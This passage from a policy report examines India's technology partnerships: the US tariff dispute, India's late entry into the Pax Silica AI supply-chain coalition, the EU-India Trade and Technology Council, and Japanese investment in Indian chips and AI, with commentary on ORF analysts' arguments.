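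The proposal came two months after the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a newer chip than either of these. In *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, Jeffrey Bean, who works on technology policy at ORF America, argued that this decision did not fit Washington's own account of the stakes. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the expectation that rivalry with China will guarantee India better access. The comparison has limits, because the used chips were meant to save money and the proposal did not stop Indian companies from buying new ones.

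Tariffs caused a more open quarrel. American duties on Indian goods reached 50% before the US Supreme Court blocked them, according to the IANS news agency report *Favourable view of US slides among Indians* (Prokerala, 2026). Bean argued that unpredictable tariffs would undermine technology partnerships too, because a chip plant or minerals refinery is a five-to-ten-year investment and companies need to know what tariffs its output will face.

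Dhruva Jaishankar of ORF America sounded less worried. He said in ORF America's *In the News* (2026) that trade between the two countries would keep growing, even though an interim trade deal was "in limbo" in May 2026. The two views are compatible, because existing trade in services and finished goods can grow during a tariff dispute while companies put off decisions about new factories. Bean's concern matters more for semiconductors.

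Ray predicted in 2024 that the two countries would "only" grow closer over the next decade. The tariff dispute was an early setback, but official technology cooperation continued.

### India's late entry into Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica, its coalition on AI supply chains, on 12 December 2025 without India. Bean listed India among the "worrying omissions", alongside Canada, Taiwan and the European Union, which attended as guests. He also reported that experts and officials thought the preparations had been rushed. He called for American purchase guarantees and a way to admit new members.

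India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit, ten weeks after the launch. Membership brought few obligations, because the *Pax Silica Declaration* mostly states shared beliefs, such as the importance of reliable supply chains to economic security. India could therefore join without promising to follow American policy elsewhere, which suits its policy of strategic autonomy. Pant and Lall had argued that Indian policymakers, who avoided strong partnerships during the Cold War to protect their country's autonomy, now see them as a way to increase it.

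The argument is strongest when India can choose among several suppliers. A coalition built around American chips and data centres could reduce dependence on China but increase it on the United States. Bean, writing from Washington, called digital sovereignty in AI a "trap" that the United States wanted its partners to avoid, though many Indian officials would call it a goal.

Bean was more favourable to Pax Silica after its second summit, in June 2026. By then he counted 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan as members. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, he judged it the best-placed group for protecting AI supply chains, because each partner can contribute what it does well through separate agreements with Washington. But he found few tangible results, among them a training scheme with Stanford University and a project to modernise ports and customs, which will start in Panama and may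 later extend to India. He wanted investments, minerals contracts or construction to begin by the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026.

On 15 November 2026 India signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine other members: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. According to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), the ten agreed on a common way to identify the technologies and infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, and promised to protect them together. The US State Department said that the declaration turned shared principles into a "working partnership". Less than a year earlier, India had been left out of the group.

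The declaration still has little practical content. Makhana Mornings' short explainer *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) notes that the text covers software, materials, energy, ports and communications, and that the participants intend to set up working groups. The declaration sets aside no money for India and gives Indian companies neither manufacturing contracts nor assured access to restricted technology. The signatories also avoided naming China and did not draw up a new list of banned suppliers. Bean asked for concrete progress, and by that standard the declaration is another statement of intent.

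### American opinion of India

On 30 October 2026, ORF America and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which surveys Americans on foreign policy each year, published a joint report on American views of India. The July survey asked US adults to rate India on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The average was 51, up from 47 in October 2025. *American views of India edge up after 3-year slide* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described the rise as a recovery after three years of decline.

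EconoTimes' *U.S. Adults Rate India 51 as Party Gap Widens, Chicago Council Finds* (2026) reports that Democrats rated India eight points higher than Republicans did, a wider gap than in 2022. It also reports that a separate Pew poll in September found an average of only 46 on the same scale. Pollsters can get different results from the same question, so the two averages don't show that opinion fell over the summer. But they differ by more than the rise the Chicago Council found, which is a reason not to make too much of the recovery.

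At the launch event, ORF America reported that Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to support expanding technology cooperation with India, lowering tariffs on its goods and admitting more skilled workers. Republicans were more likely to support military cooperation against Chinese influence in Asia. Adults under 30 viewed India less favourably than those over 60.

These results make it less certain that concern about China secures both parties' support for the partnership. Republican voters are keener on military cooperation, yet a Republican administration is running TRUST and Pax Silica, which depend on trade, investment and technology. IANS reported that 45% of Indians viewed the United States favourably in Pew's 2026 survey, down from 54% a year earlier, and only 18% approved of Trump's tariff policies.

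## The European Union and Japan: AI and semiconductor partnerships

India's tariff dispute with Washington gave it another reason to look for technology partners elsewhere. The European Union has a large market and strong research laboratories, and Japan makes much of the machinery and many of the chemicals that chip factories need. ORF seems to have written much less about either than about the United States, and its recent work on Japan has involved more meetings than papers.

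### The EU–India Trade and Technology Council

Narendra Modi and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, set up the EU–India Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in April 2022. India had no such body with any other partner, and the EU had only one, with the United States. Indian ministers and European commissioners meet to set the council's direction, and three working groups of officials carry out the rest of the work. One group covers strategic technologies, including AI and chips, another covers clean energy, and the third covers trade and supply chains.

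In November 2023 the EU and India signed a memorandum on semiconductors. They intended to exchange information about their chip industries, find subjects for joint research and promote skills, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU and India sign agreement on semiconductors* (2023). The Indian cabinet's summary, PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves MoU between India and the European Commission on Working Arrangements*, mentions no budget or projects. The memorandum lasts until both sides agree they have achieved its goals or one withdraws.

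The ministers were more specific when they met in New Delhi in February 2025. In a joint statement published by the EEAS (2025), the EU's diplomatic service, they agreed to explore joint research on chip design and on combining separately made chips in one package. They also promised an exchange programme for students and young engineers. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, and the India AI Mission, a government AI programme, agreed to share research questions on trustworthy AI and to cooperate on large language models. The only sum mentioned in the statement, about €60 million, was for research on electric-car batteries, marine litter and hydrogen from waste.

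At a summit in January 2026, the leaders announced that they had finished negotiating a free trade agreement but had not yet signed it. They also endorsed an agenda for the years to 2030, published on Modi's website, narendramodi.in, as *Towards 2030* (2026). On chips, the two sides agreed to implement the 2023 memorandum and to design and prototype chips for AI, combining Indian designers with European research facilities. On AI, they added work on multilingual training data and on safety testing, with India's AI Safety Institute taking part. They also planned to use the TTC to discuss protecting sensitive technologies.

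The ministers had promised to hold their third meeting within a year of the second, but they met almost 17 months later, in Brussels in July 2026. Their firmest decisions were to open talks on India joining Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and to create a joint centre for electric-car charging. On AI and semiconductors they agreed only to "step up cooperation", according to the European Commission's press release, *EU and India strengthen strategic partnership with third Trade and Technology Council* (2026).

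### Trisha Ray's case for the TTC

Trisha Ray, then deputy director of the Observer Research Foundation's technology centre, wrote *Dancing on the sword's edge* for ORF just after the first TTC meeting, in May 2023. The title refers to the movement of supply chains away from China. This could bring factories to India, but a sudden break would hurt Indian manufacturers because they depend on Chinese parts.

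Ray reported that 29% of India's integrated circuit imports came from China in 2021. That is a large share, but India also had other suppliers. The 29% figure measures dependence on Chinese chips much better than the 79% figure she gave both here and in her iCET chapter, because the 79% includes solar panels.

Ray thought India was not in a position to compete with China as the United States does. She expected the EU's policy of "de-risking", which means reducing dangerous dependence without cutting off trade, to appeal more to New Delhi, though she found it vague. She also warned India against exchanging one dependency for another.

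The EU and India both want strategic autonomy. Ray described it as a spectrum from unlimited globalisation to making everything at home, an idea she borrowed from a participant in the India Trilateral Forum, a policy conference. Governments can take different positions for different industries, but Ray thought some industries were too important to hedge on. She wanted the TTC to identify them, and suggested telecoms, financial technology and some chips, especially those for cars and weapons.

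Ray acknowledged the disputes between the EU and India. The day after the two sides promised closer talks on the EU's carbon border tax, which charges imports such as steel according to the emissions from making them, officials said that India planned to challenge the tax at the World Trade Organization. The two sides also disagreed about tariffs and labour standards. Ray argued that they faced similar dependencies and could work on those in the TTC while still disagreeing about the rest.

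Events have partly supported her. The governments finished their trade negotiations despite years of such arguments, but they did so on a separate track, so the TTC deserves little credit. They have made less progress in choosing critical industries. The TTC's trade group picked three supply chains for joint work (food, drug ingredients and clean energy), none of which was on Ray's list. The TTC's technology group handles chips separately. But the 2026 agenda includes a joint assessment of both sides' vulnerabilities, which is close to her proposal.

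ORF analysis of the 2025 and 2026 EU agreements on chips and AI is hard to find. ORF has met European partners, including in its India–France dialogue and its EU-funded series on disinformation, but other institutes have been more visible on AI. In October 2025 ECDPM, a European think tank, held a dialogue on AI with the top official of India's IT ministry. ECDPM's *Full-stack ahead* (2025) names speakers from the two governments, two software companies and a Dutch institute, but none from ORF.

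### Why the EU track is slow

Outside researchers have mostly been more critical of the TTC than Ray was. Nachiappan (2025) wrote in *The EU-India Trade and Technology Council* that the council had "underperformed". He blamed differences over data, competition rules and market access, as well as companies' small role.

Sánchez-Cacicedo (2025), in *How to Leverage the EU–India Partnership on Critical and Emerging Technologies?*, put more weight on organisation. The national security councils were in charge of iCET, and named units in the two defence ministries were responsible for its start-up network. The EU, by contrast, shares many of the relevant powers with its 27 member states, and Indian officials often get lost in its bureaucracy. France and Germany have built strong ties with India independently. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) also found that member states were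 pursuing uncoordinated initiatives, and suggested that the most active states lead a joint effort.

In *Tapping into the Momentum*, Kathuria and Sánchez-Cacicedo (2025) called the division into three working groups artificial, because trade, technology and security problems cut across them. They recommended that a committee of senior officials from both sides supervise the work. They also reported a European fear that sensitive technology sent to India could end up in Russia or Iran. Their proposed remedies included tracking the origin of technology and agreeing on compliance rules.

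The criticism of the TTC's pace is fair, but later events have weakened the comparison with iCET. Sánchez-Cacicedo wrote in April 2025, before the worst of the tariff dispute, when US–India relations seemed to be advancing steadily. A company planning a chip plant may care more about a partner's predictability than its speed.

But European chip companies have not yet built on that advantage. According to *India-EU FTA*, a 2026 column in Open, none had made a binding commitment to invest in a chip factory in India, and the partnerships they had announced were still at the research stage. The IT ministry official told ECDPM's audience that India was concentrating on low- and medium-range chips. European carmakers need these in large numbers, so both sides are missing an opportunity.

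### Japan and the case for chip diplomacy

In July 2023, Japan's economy ministry and India's IT ministry signed a memorandum on semiconductor supply chains. It covers chip design, manufacturing, equipment research, supply chain resilience, and talent.

Pratnashree Basu and Harsh V. Pant, ORF's vice president for studies and foreign policy, welcomed it a month later in The Hindu, an Indian newspaper. Their commentary, which ORF republished as *A ‘fab’ way to conduct India-Japan tech diplomacy* (2023), is based on the idea that the two countries have complementary strengths. Japan has long experience making chips, and India has designers and a growing market.

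In January 2023, Japan joined the United States and the Netherlands in restricting exports that China needs to make advanced chips. Basu and Pant expected Japanese companies to lose sales as a result, and thought this made India more valuable as a way to diversify. They also saw India's agreements with Japan and the United States as a sign that its chip industry was maturing.

The complementary strengths are real, but the commentary is too quick to infer a future industry from a memorandum. A Japanese company that loses a Chinese customer for its chipmaking machines can't sell them in India until India has factories that use them. Basu and Pant gave no estimate of when that would happen or who would pay. Their claim about India's coming of age was premature, since their main examples were planned investments by American companies.

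In August 2025, Modi and Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, launched an economic security initiative and set a target of 10 trillion yen (about $68 billion at the time) for Japanese investment in India. The initiative prioritized semiconductors, critical minerals, medicines, clean energy, and information and communication technology. A separate AI Cooperation Initiative covered joint research, large language models, and links between universities and companies. According to The Week (2026), Japan said it wanted to rely less on American and Chinese AI systems. Both countries also belong to Pax Silica, which is built around American technology, so they are reducing that reliance only selectively.

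Ishiba's successor, Sanae Takaichi, visited New Delhi in July 2026 and adopted joint statements with Modi on economic security and AI. They also agreed to ease export control problems on both sides while protecting trade in advanced technology. The promise is important for India, but the Japanese foreign ministry's *16th Japan-India Annual Summit Joint Statement* (2026) does not specify which controls will change.

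### ORF's meetings with Japanese partners

ORF has been much more active with Japan than its short list of papers suggests. It held its first Raisina meeting in Tokyo in March 2024 with ORF America, Keizai Doyukai (an association of business executives) and the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation. Google, Nippon Steel, the drinks company Suntory and the investment firm Unison Capital supported it, according to ORF America's *Raisina Roundtable @ Tokyo* (2024). Its three themes were geopolitics, development and the green transition. Japan's industry minister raised supply chains and economic security, but the meeting was not mainly about technology.

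From 1 to 3 December 2025, ORF and a Japanese foundation held a closed workshop in Tokyo for more than 30 researchers and practitioners from India, Japan, Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *India in the Western Pacific* (2025) lists India's economic security interests in East Asia among the topics.

On 10 December ORF hosted a Track 1.5 conference on India–Japan economic security in New Delhi, where about 50 people discussed chips, critical minerals, clean energy and new technologies. According to The Nation Thailand's *Japan, India hold talks on economic security cooperation* (2025), the Japanese ambassador, Keiichi Ono, said government agreements would need stronger ties between companies to succeed. In a report on India–Japan relations, edited by Jhanvi Tripathi, ORF similarly called for structured dialogue between governments and business because technology changes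 faster than policy.

The two governments later listed the conference as part of their joint economic security work, official recognition that is hard to find for ORF's work on the EU. But the governments had chosen their priority sectors in August, four months before the conference, and its sessions mostly followed those sectors, so ORF was helping to carry out an existing agenda.

### What Japanese companies have built

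That list, the Japanese foreign ministry's *Fact Sheet 2.0* of July 2026, lets readers distinguish investments from intentions. The table adds one data centre contract from the August 2025 version, the *FACT SHEET on Japan-India Economic Security Cooperation*.

| Project | Stage |
| --- | --- |
| Renesas and CG Power: chip assembly and testing plant in Gujarat | Japanese investment made; mass production starting in 2026 |
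| Japan's aid agency: AI research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad | Aid provided for the centre and its equipment |
| NTT Data and Neysa: AI data centres in Hyderabad, 105 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) | Contract signed by August 2025 |
| Tokyo Electron and Tata Electronics: support for Tata's chip factory in Gujarat | Partnership launched; office planned |
| Fujifilm: chipmaking materials in Gujarat | Memorandum; operations expected around 2028 |
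| ROHM with Tata and Suchi Semicon: power chips | Two memoranda |
| MinebeaMitsumi: power chips in Tamil Nadu | Memorandum and feasibility study |
| Preferred Networks and Sarvam AI: generative AI | Memorandum |

The Renesas plant is the clearest success. Like Micron's, it will package and test chips rather than make them. Tokyo Electron's partnership is closer to what Basu and Pant had in mind because it connects a Japanese supplier of chipmaking equipment with a new Indian customer. But its success depends on Tata completing the factory.

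AI cooperation is less advanced than cooperation on chips. The most tangible results come from Japanese aid, which also supported the Indian government's data platform, AIKosh, and a trial in West Bengal of AI cameras to reduce conflict between people and elephants. These projects are useful but will do little to help either country compete with American or Chinese models.

### What each partner offers and asks

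| | European Union | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Joint research and design, access to laboratories | Investment in packaging, machinery, materials and training |
| AI | Safety testing, language data, shared supercomputing | Research aid, data platforms, company partnerships |
| Money | About €60 million for joint research, all on green technology | Public loans and a 10 trillion yen investment target across all sectors |
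| Requests to India | Stronger protection of data and patents, market access, safeguards against technology leaks | Better conditions for investors, and supply chains that do not rely on any one country |

Japan is a more useful partner than the European Union for building India's chip industry over the next few years. Even its memoranda usually identify a specific company, product and place. Japan also asks for changes that India already wants to make, such as faster help for investors.

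The EU asks India to accept more of its rules, and Indian exporters will face the carbon tax whether or not the TTC succeeds. In return, the EU offers a larger market and, if India joins Horizon Europe, a chance for Indian researchers to take part on equal terms. Those benefits could eventually exceed the ones Japan offers, but they depend on agreements that India and the EU were still completing in 2026.

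Neither the European Union nor Japan can yet supply an alternative to Nvidia's processors on the scale India needs for AI. They can make India less dependent on China for parts and materials, but India will still depend on the United States for its most advanced computing.
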